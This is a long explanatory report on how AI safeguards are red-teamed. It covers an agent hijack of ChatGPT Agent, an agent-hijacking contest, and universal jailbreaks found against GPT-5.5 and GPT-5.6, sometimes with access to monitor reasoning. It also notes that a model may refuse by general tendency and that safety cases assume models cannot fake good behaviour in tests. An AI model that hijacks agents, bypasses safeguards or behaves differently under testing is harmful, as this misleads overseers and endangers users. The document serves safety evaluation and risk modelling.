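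Both were traditional software vulnerabilities, which CAISI's staff found with help from ChatGPT Agent itself. CAISI at first thought them useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other security measures stood in the way. (CyberScoop attributed this judgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI attributes it to CAISI in its own account.) The team then found that it could get past those measures by combining the vulnerabilities with an agent hijack. The combined attack worked about half the time.

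OpenAI did not say how many attempts the 50% figure is based on. If it were five successes in ten tries, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The exact rate hardly matters here, because an attack that works even one time in five is a serious threat to a product with many users.

CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. An attack that depends on several faults in sequence fails once the developer fixes one of them, and a software fault often has a definite fix. Hijacking has no such fix yet, so OpenAI probably blocked this attack without making the agent immune to planted instructions. OpenAI's post does not mention a retest by CAISI.

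The case supports putting software security and AI specialists on the same team. Working alone, a software tester might have dismissed the two vulnerabilities as harmless, and an AI specialist might have hijacked the agent without realising how far the software faults would extend the attacker's reach. Testers should therefore not assume that an agent will behave as intended when they rate a fault in its software.

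But this is one case, and the technical account comes from the company whose product had the faults. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the collaboration but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. How often such combinations occur in other agents is an open question.

Ordinary security practice can also limit what a successful hijacker gains. In January 2026, CAISI published a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, asking companies and researchers for methods of measuring and improving the security of agents. The measures the notice lists as already in use include least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. For example, a hijacker can't use an agent to take money from the user's bank account if the agent has no access to the account.

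### The follow-up contest and CAISI's work in 2026

CAISI's main published result on agents from 2026 comes from the follow-up contest, which dealt only with hijacking. UK AISI sponsored the contest and helped design the scenarios. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the centre contributed to the analysis method and will use the data to improve its own tests. CAISI had already found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones.

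In the contest, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded against all 13, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37 scenarios, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37.

The 13 of 37 is weak evidence of progress since 2025, when every model failed everywhere. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, roughly a ninth as many as the best-defended model faced the year before, and most attacks now had to stay hidden to count.

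Unlike a typical real attacker, participants saw the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But each attack had only one turn to work, so the contest did not test attackers who adapt to the agent's responses over a longer exchange. A rate of 0.5% is also still a problem for an agent that reads thousands of outside documents a day, if even a small share of them contain well-made attacks.

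Staff of both government institutes co-wrote the paper with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the contest. The plan was to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios and current models, because attackers soon get past defences that do well on a fixed test. Developers have started to use the format to test models before release. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists Gray Swan's hijacking arena among the outside tests of the company's first open-weight model, along with a public bug bounty for hijacking attacks.

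## What the tests have found since 2024

UK AISI reported in its December 2025 Trends Report that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. OpenAI has since reported more universal jailbreaks in its 2026 models. The results differ mainly in the effort needed to find a jailbreak, which has ranged from minutes to many hours.

### Public jailbreaks in 2024

In the institute's first published tests, in May 2024, testers used basic jailbreaks to get each of five unnamed models to comply with more than half of the harmful questions on the first try, and an amateur could probably have gotten similar results.

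The British and American institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published their findings in November 2024. Publicly available jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, so there was little reason to measure how much effort an expert would need to bypass them.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

By 2025, publicly known methods of bypassing safeguards no longer worked on every system. AISI compared two unnamed systems released six months apart. The earlier one could be broken in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the later one required a new jailbreak and more than seven hours of expert work. AISI rounds the difference in time to 40-fold.

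Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the subjects that developers defend most heavily. The finished attacks worked about equally well, so the extra effort went into finding the jailbreak. Until the developer fixed the flaw, the later system would have been no safer against someone who got the finished jailbreak from its inventor.

AISI links the progress to extra layers of protection at several companies. OpenAI had introduced deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, and Anthropic had added its Constitutional Classifiers to Claude. Companies were also working harder to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly.

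This explanation is plausible, but two systems are too few to separate the causes. Without the names, readers can't tell whether one company improved its safeguards or the later system came from a more careful company. AISI also does not say whether it tested the public versions.

Other evidence from 2025 suggests that OpenAI, at least, improved its biological safeguards, since UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to bypass them by the end of its work.

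UK AISI's automated search can now do some of the work that once needed a specialist, so a task that took an expert seven hours may now take less of an expert's time.

### Differences between developers, subjects and kinds of access

The seven-hour result came from a strong system on a heavily guarded subject. AISI also compared attack times under less favourable conditions, using its stricter standard, which requires accurate answers as well.

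Experts took much longer to jailbreak one recent frontier model than another on biological requests. In AISI's latest tests, basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. AISI attributes most of this variation to how much work a company puts into its defences and which systems it chooses to give the best ones.

Safeguards can differ between models in the same family. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol and Terra have new activation classifiers, which watch the main model's internal activity and can interrupt a harmful answer while the model is still writing it, but Luna, the cheapest of the three, does not. OpenAI matched the safeguards to what each model can do, so Luna is not necessarily more dangerous. However, a red team's result for Sol is weak evidence about Luna.

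The subject of the request matters about as much as the developer. In Davies's example, the times for a single model were five hours for biology and ten minutes for other categories. That 30-fold difference is nearly as large as the difference between AISI's two systems.

AISI offers two explanations. Developers may design a monitor for one subject only, which leaves other subjects less protected. Some subjects also have fewer legitimate uses, so a developer can block more requests without hindering honest users. Hacking requests are harder to block because security staff look for the same software faults as criminals do.

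OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 monitors also did worse on cyber than on biology, flagging 80.6% of the examples in its cyber test and 94.8% of those in its biology test. They missed nearly four times as large a share of the cyber examples. The comparison is rough because OpenAI chose difficult examples for both tests, and the two sets may not be equally difficult.

Safeguards can block some malicious requests but not others, even within one subject. UK AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. A test that uses only a few requests could easily include none of these, or consist largely of them.

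How a user reaches the model also affects how well its safeguards work. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) or offer an interface that lacks some of the usual classifiers. AISI warns that both can create weaknesses that are hard to fix. A red team that attacks only the public chatbot would miss these weaknesses.

### Capability and robustness

AISI found only a weak relationship between models' capability and their robustness to attacks, although a smarter model might be expected to recognise a trick more easily. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with the success rate of attacks against them in the public contest on AI agents. The R² was 0.097, which means that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in attack success rates.

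This result doesn't establish a link, but it does little to rule one out. An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If AISI used the 19 models from the contest's follow-up benchmark, the 95% confidence interval would include 0 and extend to about 0.67, a fairly strong relationship. The contest also tested agents in simulated settings, so its data may not apply to the layered safeguards that developers put around biological information.

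Greater capability could even make a system easier to attack. If a developer upgrades the main model but keeps a weaker monitor, an attacker may be able to communicate with the model in a form the monitor cannot interpret. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much a company invests in its defences. The large differences between recent systems are better evidence for this conclusion than the R² alone.

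### Open-weight models

UK AISI's experts broke the safeguards of open-weight models faster than those of well-defended closed models. They were similarly quick with closed models from less careful developers, and on subjects that developers guard less. Weak safeguards are harder to fix in open-weight models, because users control their own copies.

Researchers have not yet found a good answer, and AISI reports limited progress even in exploratory academic work. One idea is to leave certain harmful material out of the training data, so that the model never learns information it would otherwise have to refuse to give. Early evidence suggests that this can work without damaging harmless abilities, but AISI says it is unclear how precise or effective the method would be in practice.

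In September 2025, the US government's CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

The gap is too large for small differences in grading to explain. But CAISI's mandate includes competition with China, so an independent replication would be valuable. The 8% measures resistance to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how long those models would withstand an expert who adapts. DeepSeek's 94% matters most to companies that offer the model to customers and rely on its refusals, since an attacker who downloads the weights doesn't need a jailbreak.

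Open-weight models also limit how long the safeguards on closed models can keep a capability out of reach. In December 2025 AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. The lower figure comes from an index of general benchmarks by the company Artificial Analysis. The higher one, which AISI describes as an upper bound, comes from the research group METR's tests of how long a task a model can complete. If the lag stays that short, a capability guarded today could be available within a year in a model whose safeguards anyone can remove. AISI still sees value in the delay because it gives governments and companies time to prepare.

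### GPT-5.5

OpenAI's 2026 system cards give details that AISI left out of its anonymised comparison, including the name of the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April with expanded safeguards against hacking, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Besides training the model to refuse, the company used a fast classifier to pick out conversations about cyber security. A slower reasoning model then checked each of these conversations and blocked answers that broke OpenAI's policy.

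UK AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. This is almost certainly the six-hour attack the New York Times described.

Success on every query is a stronger result than most definitions of a universal jailbreak require. Its strength depends on the number and variety of the queries, which OpenAI did not publish. OpenAI also did not say how much the testers could see of the safeguards' inner workings. It reports that GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts in UK AISI's capability tests, which shows why the safeguards matter.

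OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied kept the institute from checking whether the final setup worked. The institute gave the same account, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier configuration than the one OpenAI released, which may have been much harder to break or barely harder.

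OpenAI has other evidence for the final configuration, which blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from the company's separate campaigns with outside red-teamers. OpenAI does not say whether these jailbreaks included UK AISI's. Even if they did, blocking known attacks is easier than withstanding a new search for jailbreaks.

CAISI also tested GPT-5.5 before its release, but the results OpenAI reported concern the model's capabilities. CAISI's testers used the launch version and switched to one that refused less often when the model declined to help.

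### GPT-5.6

OpenAI described the safeguards on GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, as its most robust yet. It estimated that the safeguards on Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on its previous models. The amount blocked can rise sharply without the safeguards becoming much harder for a skilled attacker to get around.

UK AISI attacked GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI changed the system in response. The testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they saw the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. According to OpenAI, they found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round up to the launch, often within hours.

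Some of these jailbreaks kept working through long agent tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. OpenAI most wanted to prevent this kind of failure because, by its analysis, serious help with hacking takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model.

The jailbroken models also appeared to keep their abilities on public tests of offensive hacking. OpenAI ran a similar comparison on CyberGym, a benchmark of cyber security tasks, using the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak. By the jailbreak tax formula, that is a loss of less than 1%, far below the 40% Zhu and colleagues measured on an agent task.

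With the safeguards on, the same attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks in OpenAI's first round of internal testing, and on 0% after further changes. By then, OpenAI had used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years. The 0% applies to one attack that OpenAI already knew about and had worked to stop. UK AISI was looking for new attacks, and expected further testing to turn up jailbreaks similar to those it had already reported.

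Outside attackers lack this access and would probably need longer than the institute did. None of the 1,500 prepared attacks in FAR.AI's leaderboard was a universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are compatible if known methods no longer work on this system but experts with inside information can still develop new ones.

### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the highest level of hacking capability in its risk framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it "significantly more robust" than its predecessors. UK AISI tested Astra before the release, but the jailbreak testing section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions no government institute. It covers OpenAI's own searches, a test by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the work of four private firms.

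The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's own testing. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, as the company announced in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The system card includes results for other models and subjects:

| Model | Severe biology jailbreaks refused | Cyber jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 12.1% | 57.0% |
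| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.3% | 59.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.2% | 91.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.0% | 87.5% |

The improvement in the cyber column is too large to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals (88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol) don't overlap. But the test favours newer models. OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. To check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model not used in Astra's training.

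OpenAI also ran this test on the main models alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards in the public product, so the results don't measure the whole system. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3% of the biology prompts but 59% of the cyber prompts, whereas UK AISI has usually found biology better defended than cyber in complete systems. The choice of prompts and the missing classifiers probably account for the difference.

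GPT-6 Luna, the smallest and cheapest model in the family, refused more of the cyber prompts than GPT-6 Sol did. This is consistent with AISI's finding that capability is a poor guide to robustness. However, OpenAI suggests that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse, which would also affect legitimate users.

The private firms' results are stronger evidence than the refusal rates because the firms attacked the safeguards as well as the model. They could see which stage of the system had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock prohibited behaviour while leaving the model able to do useful work. Similar tests of GPT-5.6 had revealed problems that OpenAI had to fix before launch.

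This may be real progress, but OpenAI both paid for the tests and reported them, and it does not say how many hours the firms spent. Its internal searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it added protections against them.

SecureBio measured ordinary refusals in biology, not resistance to jailbreaks. The protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

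### Which trends the results support

The main published government results differ in almost every respect that affects the difficulty of an attack:

| Published | System | Subject | Access | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five unnamed models | Harmful questions | Models in public use | Basic jailbreaks | 56% to 100% compliance on the first try |
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Harmful requests | Before release | Public jailbreaks | Safeguards failed in most cases |
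| September 2025 | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Biology | Prototypes and monitors' reasoning, no account bans | Sophisticated techniques by the end | Universal jailbreaks |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Overtly malicious requests | Open weights | One common technique | 94% compliance |
| December 2025 | Unnamed earlier system | Biology | Not disclosed | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
| December 2025 | Unnamed later system | Biology | Not disclosed | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak |
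| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | Not disclosed | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak, final configuration unverified |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Monitor's reasoning, policy text, live classifier verdicts | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

It is safe to conclude that government specialists could still find universal jailbreaks as of July 2026, despite stronger safeguards. These specialists often had privileged access, so it doesn't follow that an ordinary criminal could have done the same.

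There is also good evidence that the best-defended systems now require a different kind of attack. In 2024, public jailbreaks were often enough. By 2025, an expert had to develop a new one for at least one leading system, and in 2026, FAR.AI's combinations of mostly public methods produced no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. This trend is firmer than any trend in the hours needed to break a system, which depend on how quickly one expert happened to find a weakness.

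The 40-fold difference is not a growth rate. Another increase of that size would have raised the work from seven hours to 280. The figure for GPT-5.5 was six hours, but that test covered hacking and the earlier ones covered biology, so comparing them doesn't show whether a similar increase occurred or whether safeguards got worse.

Even the two cyber results are hard to compare. GPT-5.6 had more layers of protection than GPT-5.5, but UK AISI's team had already spent time learning how OpenAI's safeguards worked. "Often within hours" could mean two hours or 20, so readers can't tell whether the new safeguards made the team's work harder.

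The results also do not support a ranking of developers. AISI withheld the names in its comparisons, and OpenAI's system cards describe only OpenAI's models. A count of the vulnerabilities in each company's cards would depend on how long the testers searched, and would make the companies that disclose the most look worse.

Measuring the trend more clearly would require the same team to attack successive systems with the same access and comparable requests. UK AISI intends to publish regular editions of its Trends Report, which would be a natural place for such a series. Extending the series to the newest models may be difficult, because the institute's early access to American systems became less certain in 2026. It can still attack new models through public products, but times measured that way would not be comparable with its results for GPT-5.6.

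## From test results to an estimate of risk

A safeguard that takes seven hours to bypass will stop someone who gives up after an afternoon but hardly slow down someone prepared to work for a year. To judge whether a system is safe to release, a developer therefore also needs to know how many people would try to misuse it, how long they would persist, how much the system would help them and how much harm they could do. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* examines what testers should measure and where they should set the threshold for a given level of risk.

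*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* is the institute's attempt at an answer, written with researchers from Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. It describes an imaginary developer whose model would give an attacker real help if it had no safeguards. Because the developer can't argue that the model is harmless, it has to show that the safeguards keep expected harm below a limit it set beforehand. Clymer and colleagues present this as one possible way to make the argument.

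### From red-teaming to a cost curve

The developer starts with a red team and a set of requests. Each red-teamer picks a request, tries to get the information out of the system, and submits the useful parts of its replies for grading. The score runs from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the helpful-only model's. The red-teamer sees the score, can submit again after five minutes, and moves on once the score is high enough. A real novice doesn't get this feedback and might lose weeks by acting on a wrong answer, so this procedure makes the safeguards look somewhat weaker than they are.

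The test gives a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after each hour of work. The curve contains more information than a single figure for expert time to jailbreak. It climbs slowly if every request needs its own jailbreak, but if the red-teamer finds a universal jailbreak after seven hours, it stays near zero until then and rises steeply afterward.

The developer then adds to each curve the time that account bans would cause an attacker to lose, which it measures in a separate test. For instance, if a red-teamer spent three hours on a request and would have lost two accounts, and a new account takes five hours to get, the developer records 13 hours for that request. The developer needs to repeat the account test only when it changes its identity checks.

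The value of rapid repair is harder to measure when the red team rarely finds a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of one successful jailbreak and giving each to a different red-teamer, to see how much each person can extract before the developer fixes the fault. This gives a steadier estimate, but it doesn't show how often attackers would find a jailbreak.

Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the test period, since an attacker may work for longer than the red team did. This gives an estimate of how long an attacker would need to get any given number of requests answered, with a range that reflects differences between red-teamers.

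### The uplift model

In clear cases, the developer can stop there. If evading the safeguards takes longer than the answers would save, specialists can conclude that the system is little use to an attacker. For less obvious cases, Clymer and colleagues propose an uplift model, which converts the curves into expected harm per year. It has seven inputs:

- a, the expected number of attempts per year
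- D, the expected damage from a successful attempt
- f(t), the spread of time that attackers are willing to invest
- p_none(t), the chance of success after time t if the developer does not release the system
- p_pre(t), the same chance with the unprotected system
- Q, the number of harmful requests an attacker would make per unit of time with the unprotected system
- E(r), the total time an attacker spends evading safeguards to get r requests answered

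Threat specialists estimate the first four quantities, using capability tests for p_pre and Q. Only E(r) comes from the red team, so even with a perfect safeguard test, most of the risk model would still depend on other evidence.

The expected harm in any scenario is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across attackers who invest different amounts of time. The uplift is the risk with the protected system minus the risk without the system. To calculate the first of these, the developer needs the chance of success with safeguards in place, p_post, which follows from

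p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r/Q is the time an attacker would spend on the project while making r requests to an unprotected system. If that time is 10 weeks and evading the safeguards takes another 20, the attacker has the same chance of success after 30 weeks as they would have had after 10 with an unprotected system.

The model assumes that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks, that a fixed number of independent attempts are spread evenly over the year, and that the AI system affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. It also assumes that attackers ask a fixed number of questions per day, and that safeguards slow them down without changing which questions they ask. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of these assumptions are false but argue that developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

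The assumption about how many questions an attacker asks needs care. If ten answers out of 100 provide most of the benefit, a sensible attacker will evade the safeguards only for those ten. The model counts the time needed to evade them for all 100, so it understates the risk. The paper advises developers to choose a high number of requests per day to be cautious. This is cautious when testing repairs, because the red team gets more answers before each fix. But in the formula above, more requests mean more time spent on evasion, which lowers the estimate of risk.

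### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 people a year attempt a serious attack. Sixty work for four weeks before giving up, 30 for 12 weeks and ten for 40 weeks, which adds up to 1,000 weeks of 40 hours each. A successful attack causes £1 billion of damage.

Without the AI system, each week of work adds 0.01 percentage points to a person's chance of success. The 1,000 weeks therefore produce 0.1 successful attacks a year on average, or £100 million of expected harm. With the unprotected system, each week adds 0.1 percentage points, so expected harm rises to £1 billion, an uplift of £900 million.

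Suppose the developer adds safeguards, and the red team finds that getting past them takes an extra hour per request. An attacker who makes 20 requests in a 40-hour week of work now needs 60 hours to do the same work. The 1,000 weeks therefore achieve as much as 667 weeks did with the unprotected system, and expected harm falls to £667 million. If the developer makes the safeguards ten times harder to evade, at ten hours per request, the same work takes 240 hours and expected harm falls to £167 million.

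A universal jailbreak gives a very different result, because each attacker has to find it only once. If that takes each attacker seven hours and they can then ask anything, the 100 attackers lose only 700 hours in total, or 17.5 weeks out of 1,000.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Expected harm per year | Uplift from the system |
|---|---|---|
| No system | £100 million | – |
| Unprotected system | £1,000 million | £900 million |
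| 1 hour of evasion per request | £667 million | £567 million |
| 10 hours of evasion per request | £167 million | £67 million |
| 7 hours once for a universal jailbreak | £983 million | £883 million |
| 70 hours once for a universal jailbreak | £825 million | £725 million |

A tenfold rise in effort cuts the uplift by 88% when attackers must repeat the effort for every request, but by only 18% when they make it once. The reported time to find a jailbreak therefore means little unless readers also know how long the jailbreak keeps working. If the developer finds and fixes each universal jailbreak within a day, attackers have to keep searching, and their effort starts to resemble that in the per-request rows.

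The example also shows a flaw in the formula, which assumes that attackers keep using the system even when it slows them down. At 20 hours per request, this assumption brings expected harm to £91 million, less than with no system at all. Real attackers would stop using the system, so the developer should use the higher of the two chances of success, with the protected system or without it.

Expected harm depends most directly on the number of attempts and the damage per success, because they multiply everything else. Suppose the developer will accept an uplift of up to £100 million a year. With 100 attempts a year, the weaker safeguards (one hour per request) fail and the stronger ones (ten hours) pass. If there are only ten attempts, the weaker safeguards also pass, with an uplift of £57 million. If there are 1,000, even the stronger safeguards fail, with an uplift of £667 million. The number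 of attempts is probably harder to estimate than the damage per success, since most people who plan such an attack try to keep it secret.

Neither input affects the proportion of the uplift that safeguards remove. At one hour per request, safeguards remove 37% of the uplift, and at ten hours they remove 93%, whether there are ten attackers or 1,000. The model is therefore more reliable for comparing two sets of safeguards than for deciding whether either is good enough.

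### Comparing the estimate with a threshold

Clymer and colleagues leave the figure for the threshold to the developer, who is supposed to convert the risk levels in its own safety framework, usually descriptions such as "high", into numbers, perhaps expected deaths or financial damage per year. With safeguards, the system should then be no riskier than an unprotected model at a capability level the framework already treats as acceptable.

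The developer sets out the argument in a safety case, which rests on three claims. The first is that the system adds serious risk only by helping novices cause harm in the way the developer studied. The second is that this risk stays below the threshold as long as the safeguards and procedures remain in place. The third is that they will remain in place for as long as the system is in use. The developer breaks each claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for them, so a reviewer can dispute a particular step.

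Much of the evidence in the example is simply "expert assessment", in which experts vouch for the choice of path, the request set, and the risk model's assumptions and inputs. The developer also has to argue that the AI model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. For this, the paper relies partly on evidence that language models could not yet fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That was a judgement from May 2025, and a developer would have to check it again for each new model.

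### Updating the estimate after release

Far more people attack a system after its release, and some of them share what they find. The imaginary developer therefore doesn't release a system whose estimated risk is above the threshold, and it keeps testing the safeguards for as long as the system is in use. If the developer predicts from a test that risk will cross the threshold, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

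A bypass bounty can provide the continuing tests if its rules match those of the original evaluation. In the invented example, suppose the developer released the system based on the ten-hour result, with an estimated uplift of £67 million. A bounty participant then reports a universal jailbreak that took seven hours to find. When the developer puts the new curve into the model, the estimate rises to £883 million, almost nine times the limit. If nobody reports anything, the developer learns less, because skilled people may have stopped looking or be selling their jailbreaks elsewhere.

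The developer has some time to act, because attackers need time to use a new jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulated this by starting attempts at random times and then assuming that the safeguards stopped working. Attackers who were partway through a project kept their progress and worked faster from then on. With the paper's example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month response was quick enough.

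Both the month and the settings are illustrative. The delay exists only for slow projects. If a jailbroken system could help someone cause large-scale harm within days, a month would be far too long, and the paper leaves such fast threats as an open problem. It also says the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests. The method therefore suits a long biological project better than some kinds of hacking.

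### How well can anyone count attackers?

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) used a similar model to estimate the risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker. The model multiplies six quantities, including the number of people with the necessary skills, the share who would try in a given year and the number of people who would die. For people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, Righetti put the rate of attempts at 0.3 per million people per year, with a hundredfold plausible range, from 0.03 to 3.

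Public records are a poor guide to how many people intend an attack. They show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend such an attack, over 30 times the recorded rate. The records can miss people because police may not publicise a plot they have stopped, and some would-be attackers give up before anyone notices. Governments with access to intelligence may be able to narrow the range, which is a reason for an institute like UK AISI to help with these estimates.

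The resulting estimate is also uncertain. Righetti estimated that if future AI systems substantially helped with both laboratory work and planning, and nobody took further precautions, the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. The 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals the central estimate without AI.

Estimates of the relative increase were closer. Righetti's central estimates imply a sevenfold rise, and those of the six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work imply a sixfold rise, from 0.1% to 0.6%. The reviewers were responding to an existing analysis, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. It does fit the worked example, where proportions were more robust than absolute amounts.

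The number of attackers may also depend on the safeguards. The uplift model treats it as fixed, but Righetti points out that someone who expects to succeed within three months is more likely to try than someone who expects to fail after a year. Weak safeguards could therefore raise both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds, and the model would underestimate the increase in risk.

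Other evidence suggests that a developer could also overestimate the risk if it treated a laboratory result as the chance of a successful attack, because laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* discusses a randomised trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work. Forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in laboratory success, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

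Modellers can show how uncertain their risk estimates are. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks experts for a range for each input. It then repeatedly draws values from those ranges and combines them, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, to produce a spread of possible risks instead of one number. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates that the best current AI raises attackers' chance of success in all but two of its hacking scenarios. These estimates assume that attackers can get access to such AI, an assumption that safeguard tests examine.

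### When one jailbreak serves everyone

In the uplift model, each attacker searches separately for a way past the safeguards. In practice, one person can find a universal jailbreak and publish it, which reduces the effort required of every attacker at once.

Return to the invented example, with ten hours of evasion per request. Suppose there is a one in ten chance each year that someone publishes a universal jailbreak that anyone can use for free. If the fault stayed open all year, the uplift would be the full £900 million. Averaged with the other nine years in ten at £67 million, the expected uplift is £150 million a year, which is over the £100 million limit. If the developer fixed the fault after a month, the average would be about £74 million, which is under it. (This ignores the delay before attackers can make use of the jailbreak.)

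The developer in this example passes if it makes repairs fast enough and fails if it doesn't, even though the red team's result is the same in both cases. The average also hides how much the harm varies from year to year. Most years look safe, so an official who judged the system by its first few quiet years could easily conclude that the harm was well below the limit.

Clymer and colleagues use the simulation and the one-month rule to deal with published jailbreaks. This is reasonable, but it works less well for a jailbreak that a small group keeps private, because the developer may not learn of it until its own monitoring detects the misuse.

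### Attackers who switch to a weaker system

An attacker whose request is refused can also try another company's product. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) uses the research group's leaderboard results to argue that a safeguard at one company is not enough if the same request succeeds at another.

Suppose, in the invented example, that a competitor offers an unprotected system half as useful to attackers as the original one. Attackers who use it cause £500 million of expected harm a year. They ignore the well-protected system because, at ten hours per request, it would let them cause only £167 million. Its developer can truthfully claim that it adds nothing to the risk. Yet expected harm is five times what it would be without AI, and stronger safeguards on the well-protected system would not reduce it.

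An estimate of uplift depends heavily on the baseline. The uplift model compares the world with and without one developer's system, and both sides of the comparison should include whatever other AI is available. But if two companies release equally capable systems with equally weak safeguards, each can claim a small uplift because the other's system is available. A safety case for a single system can't resolve this, so someone has to estimate the risk from all the systems together. Government institutes are well placed to do that because they test products from several companies.

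Switching to a model with weaker safeguards usually leaves an attacker worse off. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its safeguards did not block offensive hacking, and it helped develop exploits without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But it was much worse at these tasks than the leading American models. An attacker who switched to it would get less capable help, so the strong safeguards on the American models would still prevent some harm.

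The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a way for companies to consider such alternatives when they learn of a jailbreak. Its draft rating system for jailbreaks that enable hacking gives scores from zero to three for the capability gained, how widely the jailbreak works, and how easy it is to find and use. A jailbreak scores zero for capability if it offers nothing beyond what existing models and tools can already do, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. This avoids guessing the number of attackers. But the same jailbreak may score lower each year as open models improve, even though an attacker could still do as much damage with it. The forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advises companies not to rely on it yet.

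### Buying time to prepare

UK AISI accepts that safeguards can't keep a dangerous capability out of reach forever. The cost of building a model with a given capability has historically fallen quickly, so more and more developers can build one, and it gets harder to make sure they all safeguard it. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems are still worth having because they delay when attackers can use the capability cheaply. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what is coming and can strengthen their own systems.

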